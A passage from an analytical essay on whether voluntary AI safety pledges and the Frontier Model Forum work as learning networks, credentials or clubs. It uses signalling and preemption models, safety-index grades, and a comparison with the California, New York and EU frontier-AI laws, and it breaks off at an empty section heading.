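The best-known example is the UN Global Compact, which Kofi Annan launched in 2000. Companies that join agree to support what are now ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The political scientist John Ruggie, who helped design it, described it in 2001 as a learning network. Companies would share what they had tried and discuss it with unions and campaign groups, and good practices would gradually replace bad ones. Ruggie left out policing partly because the UN couldn't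 monitor thousands of companies and was unlikely to get a mandate to try. The Compact has since removed thousands of participants for failing to file progress reports, but it doesn't verify the reports it receives.

The club and learning accounts lead to different expectations about a program like the Forum.

| Question | Club account | Learning account |
|---|---|---|
| Which services matter most? | Those that outsiders can't have | Those that spread good practice furthest |
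| Who improves? | Members, more than similar outsiders | Members first, then outsiders who copy them |
| What if nobody checks? | Shirking spreads | Most firms still follow the norm |
| What if a duty becomes expensive? | Firms drop it unless they would lose something | Firms hesitate, because dropping it feels wrong |

In its daily work, the Forum looks like a learning network. It convenes experts from inside and outside its member companies, publishes most of what they agree on and has never announced a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) aims in part to help the field develop "shared norms around responsible model use". Safety frameworks have also spread to developers that don't belong to the Forum, as the learning account predicts.

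But companies adopting easy and useful practices is weak evidence for either account, since both predict it. Security teams might use a common scale for jailbreaks without any norm or penalty, because it spares them arguments about which flaw to fix first. Burdensome duties provide a better test, and the evidence on them favors the club account. Four of the Forum's six members have weakened or dropped promises to pause, although their staff had been meeting to discuss good practice for years. The sharing agreement also fits the club account. If members were mainly trying to teach the field, they would not have needed a year of legal work and a list of permitted uses before exchanging what they knew.

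Norms may take longer than this to form, as a defender of the learning account could reply. Frontier safety frameworks date only from 2023, and surgeons took decades to accept hand washing. The Global Compact had a decade, however, and *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, found that from 2000 to 2010 its American members did worse than non-members on the matters that were costly to change and improved only on more superficial ones. Prakash is one of the main proponents of the club account, so this isn't a neutral verdict, but it agrees with the pollution studies of Responsible Care.

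Teaching is also of little use to the Forum's members, which are already well informed. Another technical report won't help if a company understands its safety tests but releases a model early to beat a rival.

Norms could still help a club catch such a company. Employees who see a test as a professional duty are more likely to object when a manager cancels it, tell an assessor, or leak the decision. In the model, this raises the chance of discovering a breach even if the company has not adopted the norm, though someone would still have to act on what the employees reported.

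## Whether membership works as a credential

Apart from any private services, a club can offer firms only the use of its name. The name is worth having only if it changes what stakeholders believe about a firm and, as a result, how they treat it.

### When a label carries information

Economists study this problem as signalling, which Michael Spence explained in 1973 with the example of education. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find a hard degree easier to get. If the extra pay is worth the effort of getting the degree for able people, but not for everyone else, only able people will get one. The employer can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. If the degree is easy, everyone gets one, and the employer can't use it to tell who is able.

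Club membership helps outsiders identify careful firms only if those firms can earn it more easily than careless ones can. Strict standards help only if somebody checks compliance. Otherwise, a careless developer can join simply by announcing a commitment, and outsiders can't use membership to distinguish it from a careful one.

Bayes' rule shows how much a stakeholder should learn. Let $h$ be the share of developers that are careful, $u$ the share of careful developers that join, and $w$ the share of careless ones that join. Then

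$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{member}) = \frac{hu}{hu + (1-h)w}.$$

Suppose 30% of developers are careful, so a stakeholder who knows nothing else starts with a belief of 30%.

| Who joins | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that an outsider is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of careful firms, 10% of careless ones | 79% | 5% |
| 90% of careful firms, 60% of careless ones | 39% | 10% |
| 90% of both | 30% | 30% |
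| 50% of careful firms, 80% of careless ones | 21% | 52% |

A buyer's belief about members depends on $u$ and $w$ only through their ratio. Membership is strong evidence that a firm is careful when the ratio is nine to one, but no evidence when it is one to one, however many firms join. Under adverse selection, careless firms are more likely to join than careful ones, so a buyer would do better to avoid members.

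### Grades for members and outsiders

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index offers a rough test, because it grades signatories and non-signatories on the same scale. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across all six. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0, and an F 0.

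The table sets the results beside three voluntary labels. The third is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Company | Overall grade | Seoul signatory | Forum member | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | Declined |
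| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No | No public stance |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | No | Signed the safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | No public stance |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No | Signed |

The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, a gap of 0.78. The highest and lowest signatories differ by 2.33, about three times that gap. The signatories' lead comes entirely from the four that are Forum members. The other three average 0.62, slightly less than the non-signatories.

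Forum membership tracks these companies' scores much more closely. All four members outscore all five non-members, with averages of 2.07 and 0.64. If a buyer counts a grade of C or better as careful, three of the nine companies qualify. Knowing that a company signed in Seoul raises the chance that it is careful from 33% to 43%, while knowing that it belongs to the Forum raises it to 75%. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments found a similar divide, with the Forum's six members in the top six places.

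That study offers slightly more support for the Seoul pledge. Four signatories outside the Forum (Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI and Nvidia) scored about ten percentage points higher than the six companies that never signed it. But Apple's very low score accounts for about half of the difference, and several of the six don't build frontier models.

Forum members' clean lead in the Index is also recent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. Meta fell behind Z.ai as well as xAI in the December edition, as Fortune (2025) reported, and climbed to fourth in July 2026. Meta belonged to the Forum throughout, so a customer could not have learned from its membership whether its safety practices were getting worse or better.

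A buyer may be able to make this distinction by nationality, without knowing who belongs to the Forum. The Forum's members are all large American companies, and xAI is the only American company in the Index besides the four members.

Signing the Seoul Commitments is one of the Index's ten indicators for information sharing, which makes the comparison slightly circular. If every indicator counted equally within its area, though, signing would make up only a sixtieth of the total. A more serious problem is that the institute has to assume companies' reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell a careless company from a secretive one. This probably favours companies with large policy teams. Chinese companies work under rules that rely less on public documents, so the institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese law to reduce the bias.

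The grades are also low in absolute terms. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A customer who chose a developer by Forum membership would probably get one of the better ones in a weak field.

### What joining adds to a published framework

When the Seoul Commitments were new, a signature gave stakeholders a reason to expect a safety framework by February 2025. They can now look for the framework itself and, if the company has published one, learn far more from reading it than from the signature. The signature is misleading if the company hasn't published a framework.

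The Index grades frameworks separately, so companies that signed the pledge can be compared with companies that didn't. Z.ai signed and Alibaba didn't, and both got a D-. Mistral signed and DeepSeek didn't, and both got an F. None of these four had published a framework. xAI had, and it got a D. The sample is small, but publishing a framework seems to have helped a company's grade, while signing the pledge seems to have made very little difference.

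Forum membership could reveal more, because the Forum may see evidence from applicants that it doesn't publish. But a reader would have to trust the Forum's judgement without knowing the reasons for it. The Forum last announced new members in May 2024, so even a thorough check on entry would now be two and a half years old, and the companies have replaced their leading models several times since.

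A statement about safety means little if nobody independent has tested it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways to govern AI models while they are running, compares four scenarios and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, using the Forum as one of its examples. Its self-regulation scenario assumes there is no independent certifier, which is currently true of both groupings. Some of the measures it considers rely on attestations, formal statements that a system has a certain property, which it argues are meaningless without a trusted outside verifier. The Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" after finding that what leaders of three signatories, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, said about safety diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

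Joining does create a lasting record of what a company promised, because the text of the Seoul pledge stays the same while companies rewrite their own frameworks. A person who read only Anthropic's current policy might not realise that the company had also promised, in 2024, not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. This record helps people judge whether a company keeps its word, but not whether it is careful today.

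A label that customers trust could also save them time, since few will read a dozen frameworks. But a published grade is just as quick to read, and it distinguishes Anthropic from Mistral, which membership alone does not.

### Who acts on membership

Customers can make membership in a voluntary program matter by requiring it of their suppliers. According to Potoski and Prakash, American car makers require many of their suppliers, including foreign ones, to adopt ISO 14001. A supplier that drops out can lose its largest customer. No AI customer appears to have published a similar requirement that developers be Seoul signatories or Forum members.

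Business customers do ask AI developers for some kinds of reassurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls general liability and cyber insurance "practically a prerequisite" for selling to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that a government-backed certificate would matter more to developers than an ordinary fine because of its effect on corporate buyers. It uses this prediction to argue for a new scheme in which developers would earn the certificate by dealing with a specialised private regulator. Neither grouping issues a comparable certificate.

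The obvious way to test whether investors value membership is to check whether a company's shares rose when it signed. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and even a good one might not detect an effect. If signing added $1 billion to the value of a $2 trillion company, its shares would rise by 0.05%, too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements in a single morning. Anthropic's record share sale doesn't show whether membership matters to investors either, because the company had stayed in both groupings and there was no comparable sale by a non-member.

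Insurers have a stronger reason to tell careful firms from careless ones, because they pay when something goes wrong. In the nuclear industry, an operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. AI insurers don't appear to have set any such condition, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, suggests a reason. Developers' existing policies probably cover ordinary failures such as false answers, but they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. An insurer therefore has little money at stake in the severe risks that the Seoul Commitments cover, and little reason to consider whether a developer has signed them.

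Several insurers, including Munich Re and some start-ups, now sell policies written for AI. The paper argues that such a policy can be a credential, since an insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to assess the product first. So far these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents. If coverage grows, they will offer customers a better signal than membership, because a careless developer would have to pay more for a policy.

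Recruits can rarely use membership to choose between employers, because nearly all the leading American developers belong to the Forum and have signed the Seoul commitments. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he moved from one Forum member to another, and both companies signed in Seoul around the same time. There appears to be no published survey on whether membership affects where AI researchers work. Departures like Leike's suggest that researchers care about how a company behaves, which they can often learn from friends who work there.

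Governments sometimes reward members without admitting it. The EPA promised no special treatment to companies in its 33/50 program on toxic chemicals. Yet Potoski and Prakash cite a study which found that inspections of participants fell by 6.6% after the program began, while inspections of other firms rose by 8%. Such favours would be hard to detect in AI, but the public evidence suggests that members don't receive them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, citing national security, and the government later put similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. Both companies belonged to both groupings. The Future of Life Institute, which recounts these events in the Index, also notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, so its restraint counted against it with that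 customer.

### Why staying out can cost more than joining earns

Stakeholders may punish firms that stay out of a program without rewarding those that join. Potoski and Prakash compare this to workplace research that distinguishes "motivating" factors, which make employees work better, from "hygiene" factors, which only prevent dissatisfaction. Clean toilets are a hygiene factor because employees complain when they are dirty but don't work harder when they are clean. Investors in a chemical company might treat its membership of Responsible Care the same way. Membership would then only prevent a loss, which makes it difficult for a manager to justify the cost of joining to colleagues.

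The asymmetry arises even if stakeholders are reasonable. Suppose again that 30% of developers are careful, and that all of them join a club, as do 80% of the careless ones. A stakeholder should then think a member is 35% likely to be careful, only slightly above the original 30%. An outsider must be careless, so its chance of being careful falls from 30% to zero. Averaged over all developers, the updated beliefs must equal the original 30%, so when nearly every developer joins, a small increase for each of the many members balances a large drop for each of the few outsiders.

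There is little evidence that buyers punish frontier AI companies for staying out of voluntary commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never signed the Seoul Commitments, and neither is publicly known to have lost customers because of it. A buyer who avoided non-signatories would also have ruled out Alibaba, which scored higher in the Index than two signatories, xAI and Mistral.

Stakeholders also have a free-rider problem. Suppose 1,000 companies buy AI services, and each would gain $15,000 from the lower risk of disaster if all of them paid $10,000 extra to a careful developer. Together they would come out $5 million ahead. But if each payment buys a thousandth of the improvement, a company gets back only $15 of benefit for its $10,000, so it does better to buy the cheaper service and hope that the other 999 pay.

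People's stated intentions are a poor guide here. In a 2009 survey that Potoski and Prakash cite, 60% of American consumers claimed to have bought a product specifically for its environmental qualities, yet mass markets for most green products had not developed by the time their review appeared. In one experiment on clothing, information about water pollution made women more likely to buy but had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores. Similar caution would apply to a poll in which businesses said they preferred safe AI.

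Some programs get round this by giving stakeholders a direct benefit. Responsible Care required chemical plants to set up citizen advisory panels, which gave neighbours a say in how the plants managed risks. Neither AI grouping offers customers or the public anything comparable.

### The reputation that everyone shares

Some of the goodwill a club creates goes to the whole industry. If the Forum's work convinces the public that developers have biological risks under control, people will trust AI more, including AI from xAI and DeepSeek.

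The loss of trust spreads in the same way. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years, whoever owned them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima also strengthened movements against nuclear power in other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland. An operator with an excellent record could not exempt itself. A careful AI developer would be in much the same position after a disaster, unless it had a credential that the public already understood and believed.

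A shared reputation can give firms a reason to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practice at both companies. To protect the industry's name, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. They abruptly did, and the public learned less about the accident. The same operators also set up INPO to make plants safer, so an industry can hide problems and improve safety at the same time. The paper describes the Forum as a possible "germ" of something similar for AI, with a very long way to go.

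### The Dumfries House Principles and other overlapping pledges

A stakeholder who wants to use a pledge as a credential must also be able to tell the pledges apart. The large developers made commitments to the White House in 2023, to the British and South Korean governments in 2024, to the European Union through its code of practice, and to the White House again in the 2026 accord. Signing a pledge also does not guarantee a high rank in the Index. Mistral, which signed both the Seoul Commitments and the EU code, came last, below Meta, which declined to sign the code and came fourth.

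The newest addition is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for human-centred AI published on 4 December 2026. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private discussions of international affairs, ran the confidential talks that followed. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, opportunities in work and education, and fair sharing of benefits and burdens. They are not intended "to prescribe a regulatory system".

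It is unclear which companies have committed to the principles. The foundation's announcement says that employees of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) says the principles were drawn up "with" several of these companies. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline but adds that there is no list of signatories. *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) says that powerful AI companies "have put their names to" the principles. Within a day of publication, a reader could conclude that six companies had helped to write the principles, agreed to them or signed them.

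Without a roster, the principles give no company an excludable benefit, because any developer can say it supports them and none can lose the right to say so. The principles also add almost no information about the six companies that took part, because all six had already signed the Seoul Commitments and five belong to the Forum.

Vague pledges can damage better ones. In the earlier example, 90% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones join a club, so a member is 79% likely to be careful. Suppose every firm outside the club then signs a second pledge that requires nothing of its signers. Stakeholders who can tell the two pledges apart lose no information, but those who remember only that a company "has signed something on AI safety" are left with the 30% chance that any given firm is careful. Wang and colleagues found a real case of this. One indicator in their study gave a point to companies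 that had joined a body for sharing safety information. All 16 companies earned the point because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, so the indicator did not distinguish between them.

Competition between programs sometimes raises standards. Campaign groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council to certify well-managed forests, and the American timber industry responded with its own program. The campaigners attacked that program as weak, and the industry tightened its standards, although not enough to satisfy them. The pressure worked because the campaigners had a program to promote and kept telling buyers why the industry's was worse. The sponsors of AI pledges have mostly avoided comparing them. The ISEAL Alliance also publishes a code of good practice for environmental programs, and AI pledges appear to have no equivalent.

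### Holding companies to their word

The best argument for these pledges is that critics can quote them. Because of the Seoul text, a campaigner can say that a company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and didn't, rather than only that it ought to publish one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* makes this charge against the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, but couldn't make it against DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had promised nothing. METR likewise names the signatories without a framework, and the British parliamentarians who accused Google DeepMind of a breach relied on the wording of the pledge.

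Journalists have used the White House commitments in the same way. A year after the first seven companies made them, MIT Technology Review asked each one what it had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues point to research, based on interviews with companies and campaign groups, which found that an older ranking of technology and telecommunications companies gave social movements clear and newsworthy material. The Future of Life Institute hopes the Index will have a similar effect. Its two-page summary (2026) gives the aim as creating "reputational pressure" by making companies' practices visible and comparable.

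Broken promises also attract attention. The Index covers subjects from watermarking to military contracts, but Axios's headline was about the companies' retreat from their safety pledges.

This kind of exposure could in time make the credential more informative. Suppose signing a pledge is worth only 10 to a company. If critics catch a careless signatory 30% of the time and it then loses 50 from the bad publicity, its expected loss is 15, so it doesn't sign. A careful signatory faces perhaps a 5% chance of an unfair accusation, for an expected loss of 2.5, so it signs. The pledge itself imposes no penalty, but signing now carries a smaller expected loss for careful firms than for careless ones, as Spence's argument requires. If a careless firm would lose only 20 from the publicity, its expected loss falls to 6 and it signs as well. Mistral's experience suggests that the loss from bad publicity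 is currently fairly small, since its missing framework has brought it little beyond bad grades and a place on METR's list.

A company can expose itself in this way without joining anything, since critics can also quote its own framework. Most of the promises to pause that Axios wrote about came from such documents. The advantage of a joint pledge is that every signatory accepted the same words, so a critic can compare 20 companies on one question, and no company can edit the text after falling short. How useful this is depends on the wording. A deadline for publishing a document gave critics an accusation that was easy to prove. Thesis9 suggests that critics could one day quote the Dumfries House Principles back at the companies too, but they would first have to show what "prudence at the frontier" had required a company to do.

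## How legislation changes the value of joining

Lawmakers are stakeholders too, and a voluntary club can affect what they do. Before a law exists, firms may join a club to make legislation seem unnecessary. Once a law requires what members promised, firms outside the club must do the same, so membership no longer distinguishes members from other firms.

### Volunteering to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms preempt a law. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign for a compulsory standard. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the standard should be. Firms can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves enough that a stricter standard would not be worth the effort of organising.

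A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much they would volunteer. Let $L$ be the amount of care a law would require, $p$ the chance that a campaign wins it, and $K$ the cost of campaigning. If each unit of care is worth 1 to the public, the smallest voluntary effort that prevents a campaign is

$$z^* = L - \frac{K}{p}.$$

Suppose $L = 100$, $p = 0.6$, and each unit of care costs developers 0.5. A campaign would then cost developers 30 on average.

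| Cost of campaigning | Voluntary care that prevents a campaign | What developers do | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80 units, costing 40 | Volunteer nothing and risk the law | 48 |
| 30 | 50 units, costing 25 | Volunteer 50 units | 50, instead of 30 from a campaign |
| 48 | 20 units, costing 10 | Volunteer 20 units | 20, instead of 12 from a campaign |
| 66 | None | Nothing, because nobody would campaign | 0 |

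Developers volunteer most when the threat of legislation is serious but a law is still worth avoiding. If campaigning for a law costs less than 24, they would rather risk a law than volunteer. If it costs 60 or more, they face no threat of legislation.

In the two middle rows, both sides gain from preemption, because the public gets more than a campaign would have won on average and developers pay less. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which this happens once the cost of political influence is included. They also found that American firms released smaller amounts of toxic pollution where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

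The public can lose if it misjudges what it is getting. Suppose developers promise 50 units and deliver 10, and nobody notices. The public doesn't campaign and gets 10, when a campaign would have been worth 30. This is a serious risk for the Seoul Commitments because outsiders can rarely check what AI developers do in private.

### Why a full roster helps

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested how people respond to voluntary programs. They asked voters, activists and government officials about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food. They then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. In some versions every company took part, and in others only half did. The effort was either substantial (containers with 70% recycled material) or modest (30%).

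In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, companies' participation mattered more than the substance of their efforts. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies made a modest effort, and 4% when all made a substantial one. These were reactions to packaging rules, and people may be harder to reassure about biological weapons.

An industry that wants to prevent a law should seek many members and easy standards, which is roughly how the Seoul Commitments turned out. A program meant to serve as a credential needs few members and strict standards. Preventing a law also gives a single firm little reason to join, because a developer that stays out still benefits if the law is prevented. This motive applies mainly to the largest firms, whose absence could cause the effort to fail.

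### Evidence about AI developers' motives

The timing of the early commitments fits the view that companies make them to preempt legislation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that American developers made voluntary commitments after several congressional hearings and a White House meeting. But the White House asked for those commitments, so the companies may have agreed because the request was hard to refuse.

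If the commitments were meant to prevent legislation, they mostly failed. The EU passed its AI Act in the same month as the Seoul summit. A few months later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models. The governor vetoed it but signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act that December.

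Companies may have had more success weakening these laws. An analysis by the California Assembly reports that SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, one of several changes made to answer opponents. A later California Legislature analysis reports that the bill's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and its penalty for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The voluntary programs may have made these concessions easier to defend, but no public evidence shows that the programs caused them.

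AI companies have also asked for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but that law mostly required things Anthropic already did. A company supporting a bill that forced it to change its practices would be stronger evidence against the preemption account.

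Such requests can still be sincere. A developer may refuse to slow down alone but welcome a law that also slows its rivals, as one would expect from Gan's model of the race. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

A careful firm also has a reason not to volunteer too much. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that regulates itself strictly reveals that it can comply cheaply. If a law passes anyway, regulators may enforce it most strictly against that firm, so it may do better to blend in with the rest of the industry.

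### What the law requires in late 2026

Three laws now cover much of what companies promised in Seoul. The two American laws are nearly identical in places, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* show.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most safety duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
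| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework? | Yes | Yes | No, but they must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Follow it? | Yes | Yes | The duty to reduce risks applies whatever a framework says |
| Report incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious ones, without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

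Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In Europe, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce its risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU delayed some other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that it kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models. Developers of models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

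The laws cover the eight Seoul commitments unevenly.

| Seoul commitment | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Summarise the results on release, and send the state summaries about internal use, normally every three months | Evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks |
| II. Set thresholds | Describe them; the company chooses the level | No fixed threshold for acceptable risk |
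| III. Explain safeguards | Describe them, including security for unreleased models | Reduce the risks and secure the model |
| IV. Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Only if the company's framework says it will | No automatic halt, but the Commission can require safeguards |
| V and VI. Invest, assign roles and follow the framework | Follow the framework and describe internal governance; no minimum spending | No minimum spending |
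| VII. Be open with the public | Publish the framework, any major change to it, and a report on each new model | Disclosure goes mainly to regulators and businesses that use the model |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Report how far outside evaluators took part, even if they did not | The Commission can carry out its own evaluation |

SB 53 would have removed some of the excuses that companies made under the Seoul pledge. Google, for example, defended its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the public release "experimental". SB 53 requires the report no later than deployment, which it defines as making a model available to others for use. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would have struggled to apply that exemption to a free public service.

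Following a framework is now a legal duty too. When critics accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rules in February 2026, SB 53 was already in force. If the model was large enough for the law to cover, California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide what OpenAI's wording meant, which nobody had the power to do under the Seoul Commitments.

A company can still avoid a breach by changing its framework, which both states allow if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking SB 53 if it met this condition. The law may even encourage vague promises, since a company that chooses to write a precise rule risks a penalty for breaking it.

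### What a covered promise is worth

Potoski and Prakash's test counts only what a program requires beyond the law, so a large developer in California gets no credit for publishing a safety framework under the Seoul pledge. State law already requires one, and a customer who sees the framework learns only that the company obeys the law on that point.

In the simple model of joining and shirking, membership was worth 60 and the club's duties cost 40. Suppose a law makes three quarters of those duties compulsory for everyone. The remaining duties cost 10, and if the credential loses value in proportion, it is worth 15. A compliant member's gain falls from 20 to 5, so it would leave rather than pay a membership fee of 8, which it would have paid before the law.

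Shirking also becomes less tempting because it saves firms less. If the club catches one shirker in five, the further penalty needed to deter shirking falls from 140 to 35. A law can therefore make a club easier to police but also give firms less reason to belong to it.

The Forum is better placed than the Seoul Commitments to survive this change. Its private warnings about threats keep their value, since neither state's law offers companies a substitute. SB 53 may also make the Forum's guidance more influential. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and six of the largest developers work out what they agree on through the Forum. Only members have a vote in the body that produces this guidance. The statute does not mention the Forum, so this advantage depends on regulators and courts accepting the Forum's papers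 as evidence of a consensus.

Legislation can also make a company's safety claims more believable. California and New York forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California also protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report violations to the authorities. This could make hidden breaches more likely to be discovered, although late amendments removed contractors from the protection.

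The incident reports will help outsiders much less. Both states keep them confidential and will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A customer will not be able to tell which developer had an incident. Most categories of reportable incident also require actual harm, so a company that skips a test or exceeds its own threshold may have nothing to report.

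New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the regulator must publish the names of those that have filed (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). This list will be more reliable than the Forum's inconsistent web pages, but it will show only which companies have registered. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and it applies to companies with revenue above $500 million.

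### Penalties a large developer can afford

SB 53's maximum penalty is small compared with what a developer might gain from breaking its framework. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $100 million by holding a model back for a month. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it from releasing the model, even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is about $1.5 billion, so a 7% chance of paying it in full would be enough to deter the release.

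The European penalty is a credible deterrent if the Commission is willing to use it. The American penalties will work mainly through embarrassment, since a court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules would carry more weight than a campaign group's accusation.

### What remains voluntary

Unlike Commitment IV, neither American law itself requires a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes earlier California proposals that included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, but SB 53 contains neither.

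Legislation now covers many of the less burdensome duties, leaving the clubs with those that could make a firm lose its lead. The Seoul Commitments could therefore still add something to the law, but only where they are hardest to verify and most burdensome to keep.

Some companies also fall outside the laws. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue need not publish a safety framework in either state, however capable its models are. A developer with more revenue is still exempt from the American rules on frontier models if it trains with less than $10^{26}$ operations. The Seoul pledge has no such gap because it covers any general-purpose model that matches the best available. The gap could become important as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model* that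 12 developers had disclosed 33 models above the EU threshold by June 2025, and that far fewer models exceeded the American threshold.

A company's legal obligations also depend on where it offers its models. A Korean or Emirati signatory that keeps its models out of these markets has only its pledge to observe. DeepSeek never made the pledge, but the EU's rules apply to it if it offers a large enough model in the EU.

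The EU also runs a voluntary program under its AI Act. Companies that sign its code of practice have an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it by other means. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the regulator. Signing thus brings an excludable benefit that neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Forum can offer, and the law would still bind a company that left the program.

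### The clubs as a template for legislation

Defenders of the voluntary commitments can reply that the commitments lost their distinctive value because laws copied them, which is a success. SB 53 and the RAISE Act support this reply. Both legislatures found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They also found the reporting inconsistent and insufficient, and concluded that it had to become compulsory. Jessica Green hoped for the same move from voluntary to compulsory rules in climate policy.

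The Seoul pledge deserves only part of the credit, because the first frameworks came before the summit and the legislatures refer to companies' practice rather than to the pledge. But if the pledge persuaded more companies to write frameworks, it helped lawmakers present the requirement as normal and made it harder for companies to call it impossible.

Copying existing practice also had a drawback, because it left companies free to set their own thresholds. Schuett and colleagues saw a case for giving companies some freedom at first, because developers were best placed to invent safety practices and regulators knew too little to write detailed rules. But they also called for close oversight by regulators and outside experts, and expected the rules to become more specific over time.

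New York has gone further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write additional rules on reporting and publication. The law firm Wiley describes these powers in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California relies on its emergency services office to receive reports and on its attorney general to sue. Neither state requires an independent audit.

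### Pressure from the federal government

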